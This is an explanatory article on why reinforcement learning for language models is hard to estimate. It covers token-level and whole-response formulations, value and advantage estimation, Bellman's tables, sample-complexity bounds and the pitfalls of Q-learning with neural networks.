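# Why reinforcement learning on language models is hard to estimate

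## How does writing text become a reinforcement learning problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Researchers developed most of its methods on games and robots. Developers of large language models now use it as a late stage of training. Before that stage, a neural network learns to continue text from trillions of words, which produces the base model. The base model then answers prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it according to the scores its answers receive. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score can come from a model trained on human preferences, a unit test for program code, a mathematical verifier or a fixed rule.

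The score is a single number, usually given only after the answer is complete, and it doesn't show which words helped. The scores also don't show exactly how well the model would do on average, because a training run samples only a small fraction of what the model could have written. Training therefore has to estimate everything it needs beyond the raw scores, and a bad estimate pushes the model in a bad direction.

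### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) approximates one word as 1.25 tokens. Vocabularies have grown, though not steadily. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 50,272 tokens for OPT (2022), 32,000 for Llama 2 (2023), about 152,000 for Qwen2.5 (2024) and 201,088 for gpt-oss (2025).

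Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. A sampling program draws one token accordingly and appends it, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the longer text. This goes on until the program draws a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length. The complete text written for a prompt is the response. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response $y$, the probability of the whole response is a product:

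$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. *Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) represents this process as a tree. Every unfinished text is a node, every possible next token is a branch with a probability, and a complete response is a path from the root to a leaf.

### The decision process

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a Markov decision process, which describes a task as a sequence of choices. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Lambert's *Lecture 3* maps the parts of this process onto a language model, and *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) adds the horizon.

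| Part | General meaning | In text |
|---|---|---|
| State | the situation in which a choice is due | the prompt and all tokens written so far |
| Action | the choice | the next token |
| Transition | the rule that leads from one state to the next | append the token |
| Reward | the score that follows an action | usually 0 until the end, then one score |
| Horizon | the largest number of steps | the token budget |
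| Policy | the probability of each action in each state | the model's next-token probabilities |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model is already a policy. An episode, also called a rollout, is one response written from start to finish and then scored. A single score at the end is an outcome reward, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Some training schemes also score intermediate steps, and those scores are called process rewards.

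Take the prompt "17 + 25 =" and suppose, to keep the numbers small, that each digit is one token and that the model gives real probability to only a few continuations. At the prompt it gives 0.8 to "4" and 0.2 to "3", the slip of someone who forgets to carry the one. After "4" it gives 0.9 to "2" and 0.1 to "3". After a first "3" it always writes "2". Two digits always bring the end token. A correct episode runs like this:

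| Step | State | Token drawn | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 + 25 = | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 + 25 = 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 + 25 = 42 | end token | 1.0 | 1 |

The checker runs on the text only after step 3, finds 42 and returns 1. The model writes this response with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.72. The checker returns 0 for the model's other two possible responses, 43 and 32.

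### Value, Q-value and advantage

How good is an unfinished text? The value of a state is the expected final reward if the current policy carries on from there. The Q-value is the expected final reward after a given action in that state, with the policy carrying on afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them. With $R$ for the final reward, $s$ for a state and $a$ for an action:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s, a], \qquad A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

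If rewards also arrive before the response ends, $R$ becomes the sum of the rewards still to come. Researchers working on games and robots usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but those training language models almost never do. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score belongs to the whole response, so there is no principled reason to give early tokens less of it.

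In the arithmetic example, the value of the prompt is 0.72. Writing "4" has a Q-value of 0.9 and an advantage of +0.18. Writing "3" has a Q-value of 0, since no continuation can make the answer correct, and an advantage of −0.72. One step later, the correct "2" has an advantage of only +0.10, because the model was likely to write it anyway. The advantages in any one state sum to zero when weighted by the probabilities of their tokens. For the first token, 0.8 × 0.18 − 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.

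We can't see any of these numbers in the episode, which gives only a single reward of 1 for all three tokens together. Appending a token has only one possible result and earns no reward before the end, so a token's Q-value equals the value of the text that includes it.

### What training has to estimate

Training tries to raise the expected reward of the policy, averaged over prompts and over the responses the model might give:

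$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and $p(x)$ for the probability that prompt $x$ comes up. Nobody can compute this average exactly because, as Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, the distribution of prompts is unknown and there are too many possible responses to enumerate. Trainers instead sample some prompts and responses and average the scores.

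The value of a state is also unknown, and many methods require it for thousands of states in every response. One can estimate it by sampling several continuations from the state and averaging their scores, or by training a separate network, the critic, to predict it. The policy gradient, which is the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest, is even harder to estimate. It has one component for every parameter, often billions in total, and all of them must be estimated from the same sampled episodes.

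An estimator is any rule that turns samples into a guess, and its error comes from bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the average guess and the true value, while variance is the average squared distance between the guesses and their average.

Suppose the true value of the prompt "17 + 25 =" is 0.72. One way to estimate it is to sample a single response and use its score. This estimate is always 0 or 1, but it averages 0.72 over many repetitions, so its bias is zero. Its variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. Another way is to use a critic that always outputs 0.60, which has zero variance and a bias of −0.12. An estimator's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so the error is 0.2016 for the single response and 0.0144 for the critic. Averaging $n$ responses divides their variance by $n$, whereas querying the critic repeatedly doesn't reduce its error. The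 two methods therefore have equal error at fourteen responses, and with more responses the sampled average has the lower error.

Whether bias or variance hurts training more has to be tested by experiment. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained models based on Llama-7B on human preference data, setting a parameter called λ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage estimates depend heavily on the critic's predictions (low variance, more bias). At λ = 1, they use the reward the response earned (high variance, no bias). Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. The researchers attribute this to the strong starting point that a pretrained model provides. The results come from one dataset of dialogue answers, so they don't show whether the same holds for long chains of reasoning.

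### The whole response as one action

A second way to set up the problem has no intermediate states. The prompt is the situation, the entire response is one action, and the score follows immediately. Researchers call this a contextual bandit. The "context" is the prompt, and "bandit" comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, where each pull gets one payout and has no further consequences.

In practice, the two formulations have long been used together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes its training set-up as a "bandit environment" but applies a penalty at every token for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, call the usual practice a contradiction because it treats the reward as a bandit's but computes values and updates token by token.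 Ahmadian and colleagues argue for treating the whole answer as a single action, since people judge only complete answers and modelling partial ones adds unnecessary work. This removes the need to estimate the value of unfinished texts, but it also removes a way to credit some tokens more than others.

The two formulations are equivalent as long as the text comes from the policy being trained and the only reward is the final score. The probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities, so the expected reward is the same under both, as Han and Hu show. The gradient is also the same, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, one for each token. The noise in the gradient estimate can differ, since the token-level view allows a separate correction at every state.

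*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends the equivalence to tasks where every token has a true reward that nobody can observe. The paper proves that a score for the whole response still gives an unbiased gradient if it equals the sum of the hidden token rewards, discounted if the task discounts them. This condition is strong, and a score based only on the final answer does not meet it if sound reasoning is also supposed to count.

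The formulations stop being equivalent when training is off-policy, meaning that another policy, often a slightly older copy of the model, wrote the text. The usual correction is to weight each sample by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For a whole response, this ratio is the product of all the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Token-level methods apply the ratios one at a time, which keeps the weights moderate but, as Han and Hu show, gives the gradient of a different objective. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) derives the token-level version as a first-order approximation to the whole-response one, which is accurate while the two policies stay close.

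In *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, Siboni (2026) measured what happens when they do not, using a miniature language of four tokens and six positions where every quantity can be computed exactly. At the largest gap tested, the full product estimated the improvement with a mean squared error of 2.90, against 0.296 for the standard token-level method. But the token-level update had a cosine of only 0.20 with the true gradient, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raising the product of the earlier tokens' ratios to the power 0.25 reduced the error to 0.203 and increased the cosine to 0.53.

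### How text differs from a game or a robot

Writing text is in some respects an unusually convenient environment because the transition rule is known in advance and involves no chance. The new token always goes at the end. A robot, by contrast, has to discover what happens when it pushes a cup, and a card player cannot know the next card. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the lack of dynamics to explore as the main appeal of the bandit formulation. Once the prompt is fixed, the randomness in an episode comes from sampling tokens and, if the scoring is unreliable, from the score.

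Training can also restart from any unfinished text any number of times, much as a chess program can return to an earlier position, while a robot can't undo dropping a cup. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reset" for returning to an earlier state, writing several new continuations and comparing their scores. In the arithmetic example, ten continuations of "17 + 25 = 4" would on average give nine correct answers, and the fraction that are correct is a direct estimate of that state's value. In the paper, the model picks out the first faulty step in a failed solution, and training restarts there. On programming problems, this method learned two to three times faster than either restarting at random steps or using a standard method that compares only complete responses.

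The last peculiarity, that two different prefixes never lead to the same state, is less helpful. A robot arm can reach one position by many paths, in Siboni's example, and a chess position can arise from several orders of moves, so experience from one route helps with the others. In text, the state is the whole sequence so far. Two solutions that reach the same correct intermediate result in different words are therefore in different states and stay that way, and nothing learned about one automatically carries over to the other. But because only one route leads to each state, the product of token ratios corrects exactly for how often the two policies reach it. If routes merged, the product would be correct only on average.

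Agents, which are language models that run code, search the web or use other tools during an episode, lose part of this convenience. The model doesn't choose a search engine's reply, so the transition is no longer deterministic, as *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) observes of tasks with several turns. Even the whole-response formulation is no longer a bandit, because each turn becomes one action in a longer decision process. Restarting from an earlier state is also harder. The text is easy to restore, but a deleted file or a sent e-mail is not, unless the whole episode runs in a simulated computer that can return to a saved copy. The states still form a tree, because the tool's output becomes part of the text and every state therefore records the one history that produced it.

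## Why can the values of text states not be kept in a table?

The most direct way to keep track of values is a table with one row for each state, or for each pair of a state and an action. A program looks up a value when it has to choose an action, and corrects the values as episodes come in. Researchers call these methods tabular, and they have strong guarantees in small problems. Text has too many states for a table, and it also lacks the property that makes tables efficient in other problems. Both difficulties are easiest to see in the work of the American mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed the theory of such tables in the 1950s.

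### Bellman's method and its limit

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, studied processes in which someone makes a series of decisions and wants the best final result. The classical approach was to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return of each and pick the highest. Bellman observed that nobody needs that much information. A rule that gives the next decision in terms of the current state is enough. For such a rule to be optimal, the remaining decisions must be optimal for whatever state the first decision led to, which Bellman called the principle of optimality. If $f_N(p)$ is the best achievable return from state $p$ with $N$ decisions left, and $T_k(p)$ is the state that decision $k$ leads to, then

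$$f_N(p) = \max_k f_{N-1}(T_k(p))$$

To find the best return with ten decisions left, we therefore need only the best returns with nine left.

One of Bellman's examples shows how much work this can save. A machine can dig in either of two gold mines. Each time, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold left in that mine or breaks down for good. After ten successful digs, the machine could have visited the mines in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 different orders. But the gold that remains depends only on how many digs took place in each mine, and there are just 11 possibilities. Because many histories end in the same state, a table for all ten decisions needs only 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rows.

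A table of values becomes too large when a state consists of many separate quantities. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, pointed out that if each of $N$ quantities can take $M$ values, the table needs $M^N$ entries. If each quantity can take 100 values, three quantities need a million entries, more than the computers of the time could handle, and each additional quantity makes the table 100 times larger. Bellman had named this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality in 1957.

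Bellman and Dreyfus wanted to use more computing time to make up for "additional memory capacity, which does not exist". They replaced the table with a polynomial and stored only its coefficients. For five quantities, this reduced 10<sup>10</sup> table entries to 252 coefficients, or 3,003 for a more accurate version. In a test with one quantity, the polynomial gave 1.782 and 8.666 where the table gave 1.77 and 8.67. A polynomial can fill the gaps between table entries because neighbouring states in such problems have similar values. Token numbers have no such order. Tokens 4,071 and 4,072 in a vocabulary may be unrelated words, so fitting a smooth curve to token numbers doesn't help predict the values of text states.

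### How many texts there are

A state is a text of $t$ tokens, each of which can be any of the $A$ tokens in the vocabulary, so there are $A^t$ possible texts of length $t$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> texts of length 10 and about 10<sup>470</sup> of length 100. With the 201,088 tokens of gpt-oss, there are about 10<sup>530</sup> of length 100. These counts are for a single prompt.

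With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more possible texts of 18 tokens (roughly fourteen English words) than atoms in the observable universe (commonly estimated at 10<sup>80</sup>). Better hardware hardly helps, since each additional token makes the table 50,000 times larger, and memory would have to double almost sixteen times to hold it.

Text also needs a larger table than the gold mines for the same number of choices, because different sequences of mines can lead to the same state but different prefixes (unfinished texts) never do. Ten choices between two mines produce 55 states in which a decision is due, whereas ten choices between two tokens produce 1,023.

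### Value iteration

Value iteration is the repeated use of Bellman's equation until the numbers stop changing. It computes the optimal value of each state, which is the expected final reward if the best possible policy carries on from there. (The value defined earlier assumes that the current policy carries on.) The general update is

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

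Here $k$ counts the passes through the table, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The program starts with a value of 0 for every state. For each state, it then computes each action's immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may follow, and stores the highest result. When it has updated every state, it has completed one sweep and begins another.

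In text, appending a token has only one possible result and earns nothing before the end. If $sa$ is the text $s$ with token $a$ appended, the update shrinks to

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a V_k(sa)$$

and a complete text keeps its score as its value. For responses of ten tokens, ten sweeps carry the scores from the complete texts back to the prompt. A single sweep is enough if the program works backwards from the longest texts.

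Each sweep of value iteration has to cover every state, and the program also needs the score of every complete text. Even if the table fit in memory, value iteration would be pointless here, because a program that has scored every complete text can pick the best one directly.

### Tabular Q-learning

Q-learning avoids the sweep. It keeps one number for each state-action pair and learns from episodes, so it changes only the entries for pairs that come up. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities either. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the program makes this change:

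$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how far the entry moves. Suppose the entry is 0.5, the reward is 0, the highest entry in the next state is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The entry rises by a tenth of the difference between 0.5 and 0.9, to 0.54. After the last token there is no next state, so the entry moves towards the score.

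The table's entries are sure to approach the optimal Q-values only if training visits every state-action pair repeatedly. One visit is rarely enough because each update carries information about reward back only one step. A reward at the end of a text first changes the entry for the last token. The entry for the token before it can change only when a later episode passes through the same state again.

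### A language of two tokens

Both methods are easy to follow in a language with two tokens, a and b, where every response is exactly ten tokens long. The checker gives 1 to a single string, say abbabaabba, and 0 to the rest. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 complete strings. The model chooses a token after every text of zero to nine tokens, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 states. Each state has two actions, so the Q-table has 2,046 entries.

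All entries start at 0. The program always takes the action with the higher entry and tosses a coin when the two are equal. Because $\alpha$ is 1, each update replaces the old number. Every choice is a coin toss until the first success, because a failed episode only replaces 0s with 0s. Each of these episodes succeeds with probability 1/1,024, so the first success takes 1,024 episodes on average. The number varies widely between runs. Half of all runs succeed within 710 episodes, and more than a third need over 1,024.

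The first success sets only the entry for the correct last token to 1. The entry before it changes only when the program reaches the correct nine-token prefix again, which takes another 512 episodes on average because the other choices are still coin tosses. The next entry takes 256 more, then 128, and so on down to 2. On average, the program needs 1,024 + 512 + … + 2 = 2,046 episodes before it can follow the table from the empty text to the rewarded string.

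If the program waits until the episode ends and then updates its entries from the last token to the first, it avoids half of this work, because one success sets all ten correct entries to 1. It still needs an average of 1,024 attempts to reach that first success. Keeping a list of failed strings and never repeating one lowers the average to 512.5, and no method can lower it further when every string is equally likely to be the right one.

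Larger vocabularies and longer responses give these numbers:

| Vocabulary | Length | Complete texts, and average random attempts | Decision states | State-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 2,046 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 2,097,150 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10 | 10 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
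| 50,000 | 2 | 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 50,001 | 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 50,000 | 10 | 9.8 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>42</sup> | 9.8 × 10<sup>46</sup> |
| 50,000 | 100 | 7.9 × 10<sup>469</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>465</sup> | 7.9 × 10<sup>469</sup> |

Even with a vocabulary of two tokens, there are too many strings of length 100 to search. A computer that checked a billion strings per second would need about 40 trillion years for the average search.

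### Rows that nobody visits twice

Memory alone doesn't rule out a table, because a program can add a row when a state first comes up instead of reserving memory for every possible text. A million responses of 1,000 tokens would create at most a billion rows, which fit on an ordinary disk.

Most rows of the table would never get a second visit. Suppose that two responses to the same prompt, identical so far, continue with the same token with probability 0.8. They then share their first 10 tokens with probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11, and their first 100 with probability 0.8<sup>100</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Responses visit the rows for short prefixes often enough to make their averages reliable. But a row for a 100-token prefix will almost certainly hold the outcome of only one episode, a 0 or a 1, and no later response will reach that prefix to use it.

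A table also can't use what is learned about one text to update the value of another. After a thousand episodes in which "So x = 7" usually led to a correct answer, the row for "Thus x = 7" still holds its initial value. Unless the designer supplies a rule for merging equivalent texts, the program has to learn the value of each separately.

### How many episodes are enough?

For tabular problems in general, theorists know almost exactly how many episodes learning takes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of episodes of order

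$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

$S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, and $\varepsilon$ the largest allowed gap between the expected total reward of the learned policy and that of the best policy. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so $\varepsilon$ can be anything up to $H$. The transition probabilities are unknown and may differ from one step to the next.

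This is a minimax rate, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee a better one for the hardest problem of a given size, as earlier work had already established. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) calls it the sharpest known bound of its type in any setting of reinforcement learning. According to Zhang and colleagues, the rate stays the same even if the algorithm can sample any state and action directly, without playing through an episode to get there.

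Putting 10<sup>470</sup> in place of $S$ gives the wrong bound for text, because the formula also covers environments where actions have random results with unknown odds, and an algorithm needs many episodes to learn those odds. In the two-token language, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the formula gives 1,023 × 2 × 1,000 / 0.01, or about 205 million episodes, while trying every string once takes only 1,024. Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound that falls as the environment becomes less random. When nothing is random, this bound is still of order $SAH^2/\varepsilon$ episodes, about 2 million in the example, because the algorithm still has to discover where each action leads.

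In text generation, the transitions are known and deterministic, so only the scores have to be learned. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) notes that this makes the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit. The number of episodes needed then depends on the number of possible responses, $A^H$ for each prompt, and no longer includes the factors for randomness and unknown transitions.

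The number of possible responses, $A^H$, is still exponential in the length. Suppose one response is rewarded and each of the $A^H$ candidates is equally likely to be the right one. A failed attempt eliminates one candidate and leaves the others equally likely. After $n$ different attempts, the probability of having found the right response is $n/A^H$, whatever algorithm chose them. The search takes an average of $(A^H+1)/2$ reward queries (calls to the checker), or about 4 × 10<sup>469</sup> for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. More generally, Foster and colleagues write that without further assumptions there is "no hope" of learning a near-optimal policy except by enumerating the responses.

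Those further assumptions have to connect the responses to one another. Steier lists several quantities that can replace $S \cdot A$ when states share structure. For example, if rewards and transitions depend linearly on $d$ known features, one algorithm needs on the order of $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of the number of states. For text, Foster and colleagues cite a method that needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ reward queries when $d$ features are enough to describe the best policy, though nobody knows whether it can run in a reasonable time. These guarantees depend on having the right features. Steier warns that applying the linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network violates their assumptions and can give false confidence.

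Shared structure doesn't always remove the exponential either. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analysed a model that applies the same weights to every text, in a setting where each prompt has exactly one correct response. With $k$ possible tokens and responses of length $N$, a policy that picks tokens uniformly at random finds the correct response with probability $k^{-N}$. They show that a model learning from such samples makes on the order of $k^N/\gamma^2$ mistakes, where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones. No algorithm can guarantee substantially fewer mistakes in the worst case. The shared weights could apply what the model learns from one text to others, but the model learns almost nothing while every attempt scores 0.

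### Most of these texts are gibberish

Hardly any of the 10<sup>470</sup> texts make sense, and even fewer attempt the problem in the prompt. The count therefore consists mostly of meaningless strings whose values nobody needs to know.

The objection is right that sensible texts are a tiny fraction of all possible texts. If only 10 of the 50,000 tokens make sense at each position, only one in 10<sup>370</sup> texts of 100 tokens is sensible. The objection is also right that vocabulary size is a poor guide to how hard a particular prompt is. For "17 + 25 =", the model in the earlier example could write only three different responses, which would easily fit in a table.

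A table starts with the same value for sensible and meaningless prefixes. Q-learning can find out that a string is worthless only by generating it and receiving a reward of 0, and it can't use that reward to judge another meaningless string that differs by one token. The knowledge of which tokens make sense has to come from whatever proposes them. A pretrained language model provides this knowledge by giving nonsense almost no probability.

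Even if a filter removed all the nonsensical texts, the table would be too large. Ten sensible tokens at each of 100 positions allow 10<sup>100</sup> texts. If only one position in five had a real choice, with two options each time, a solution of 1,000 tokens could take 2<sup>200</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. Many of these would be the same argument in slightly different words, but each would need its own rows.

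## Why does Q-learning with a neural network not remove the difficulty?

A table fails because it has to learn the value of every text separately, whereas a neural network can apply what it learns from one text to others. The network takes the state as input and calculates the Q-values with the same parameters for every state. When training corrects the estimate for "So x = 7", those parameters change, and the estimate for "Thus x = 7" usually changes too, even if no episode has reached that text. The program stores only the parameters, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of states.

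Instead of correcting a table entry, training reduces a loss, which measures how wrong the network is:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

As in the table, the estimate moves towards a target, which is the immediate reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. Here $\bar\theta$ is an older copy of the parameters $\theta$, which keeps the target steady for a while. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning, and they use the term bootstrapping for the use of the network's own estimates in the target.

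The method became famous in 2015, when Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it to learn 49 Atari games from screen images and scores. Their program, the deep Q-network (DQN), stored past play and learned from it repeatedly. Atari games suit this approach because similar screens usually have similar values, the controller allows at most 18 actions, and many games award points every few seconds. DQN also used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for only 0.004% of its size. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands and usually receives one reward at the end, which trainers don't discount. Similar texts can also have very different values, since one wrong digit can ruin a solution.

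### The cost of the maximum

People often say that Q-learning is rarely used on text because computing the maximum in the target takes too much computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, calls it intractable to compute a maximum over up to 128,000 tokens at every position.

When each action is a single token, the hard part of Q-learning is making the Q-values accurate, not finding the largest one. A language model already computes one number, called a logit, for every token each time it chooses the next one. A Q-network can have the same design, so that one forward pass (one run of the network on the text so far) gives a Q-value for every token. With 128,000 tokens, finding the largest Q-value takes 127,999 comparisons. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations to produce the Q-values, so finding the maximum adds less than a thousandth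 of a percent to the computation.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2024) point out in *VerifierQ* that enumeration fails when each action is a whole utterance. They put a typical sentence at 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that allows about 10<sup>94</sup> sentences, too many for a forward pass to output a value for each.

Implicit Q-learning avoids the enumeration by training a second estimate, $V(s)$, on the utterances in the data. The loss penalises $V$ more for being below an utterance's Q-value than for being above it by the same amount. With a setting of 0.9, the penalty is nine times as large, which pushes $V$ towards the Q-values of the best utterances in the data. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to agents, with one Q-value for each utterance. *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets an agent explore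 a tree of possible actions, takes the maximum over the branches it tried, and trains a network to predict the results. Both methods make the maximum feasible to compute by limiting it to actions that have been tried, so neither can reveal a better untried action.

### Errors that add up over a long text

Each token's target includes the estimate for the next state, so errors can pass back from later estimates to earlier ones. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction. Without discounting, the estimate at the start is off by 1.0 after 1,000 tokens, which is the whole difference in reward between a wrong answer and a correct one. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, the total could never exceed 0.1, because each step back shrinks the inherited error by 1%.

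Seohong Park argues in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that this accumulation is the main reason Q-learning struggles with problems of more than about 100 meaningful decisions. In ordinary language-model training, the correct next token comes from real text, so the model's errors don't enter its later targets. Policy-gradient methods have less of this problem because they can rely more on the rewards that episodes actually earned, though this makes their estimates noisier. Park also notes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, including AlphaGo and the training of language models to reason, did not use one-step temporal-difference learning. A solution of 1,000 tokens may contain far fewer than 100 meaningful decisions, but one-step updates still have to pass value estimates back through every token.

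Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would solve the problem. They used four simulated robot tasks, including one in which an arm rearranges eight cubes. For each task, they collected up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times more than usual. A transition is one action with the states before and after it. They trained four standard methods on these fixed datasets. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the eight cubes, although they could solve versions with fewer objects. The researchers then took the method that had done best on some easier tasks and made its network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters. The larger network did better on some tasks but still did not master them.

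Shortening the chain of estimates did improve the results substantially. An n-step target adds up the actual rewards over several steps before it uses an estimate, so errors pass through fewer estimates. A small experiment with an artificial "combination lock" linked the errors of one-step learning more directly to the number of steps.

The robot experiments don't show that bootstrapping caused every failure. Two of the four methods don't use temporal-difference learning, and they failed on the eight cubes too. One of these two only imitates the data. Park and colleagues give a second reason for failure, that the best action in a long task is hard to learn because it depends on the state in a complicated way. The experiments also didn't involve a language model.

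Later results on shortening the chain are mixed. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares one-step and n-step versions of the same method on robot tasks from the same collection. After further training with new experience, the average success rate was 58% for the one-step version and 57% for the n-step version. The n-step version raised success from 3% to 36% on one group of tasks but lowered it from 95% to 70% on another. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that learning only from segments of a fixed length can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) still describes accumulated bias as a frequent weakness of temporal-difference learning.

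### The highest of many noisy estimates

Even random errors in the Q-value estimates do not cancel out in the target, because the target uses the highest estimate, which is often one that is too high. Suppose every action has a true Q-value of 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 18 estimates then averages about 0.68. With 50,000 tokens, the highest estimate averages about 0.92. The target for the previous token includes this excess over 0.5, and taking the maximum at that position can add more.

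The problem is usually less severe than in the example, because real estimates come from one network and share some of their errors, and most tokens are clearly worse than the best one. But overestimation does occur in language. In preliminary experiments, Qi and colleagues changed one critical token to make a solution step wrong, and the wrong step could receive a higher value than the correct one.

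A standard remedy, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to score it, so that the same chance overestimate doesn't affect both. Extra networks take a lot of memory and compute when each has billions of parameters, and *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) notes that some methods of this kind use as many as five. Another remedy, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimates of actions that are missing from the data. This guards against overestimating them, but it can also cause the method to overlook a good action that the data lack.

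### Tokens that hardly ever come up

If a model gives a token a probability of one in a million in some state, it has to reach that state a million times, on average, to try the token once. The network can still output a Q-value for the token, but that value is based on almost no data.

Sharing parameters helps less here than it does with similar texts. Most of the network is common to all texts, but its last layer has a separate set of weights for each token. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* when they tried to steer a frozen language model with Q-values. They wanted to multiply the model's probability for each possible next token by a factor that grows exponentially with the token's Q-value. A rare token can then become likely if its Q-value is falsely high.

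The Q-estimator was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and a new output layer that produced 32,000 numbers, one per token. It learned from summaries that the frozen model had written and a reward model had scored. The estimator was meant to predict how well the frozen model would do after each token, so its targets contained no maximum, and overestimation from taking a maximum can't explain what went wrong.

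Han and colleagues compared two ways of computing the value of the next state for the target. One averaged the Q-values of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, while the other used only the Q-value of the token the model had written. The full average contains less random noise, but using the single token worked much better. They suspect this is because written tokens are usually common ones, which keeps the bad estimates for rare tokens out of the targets.

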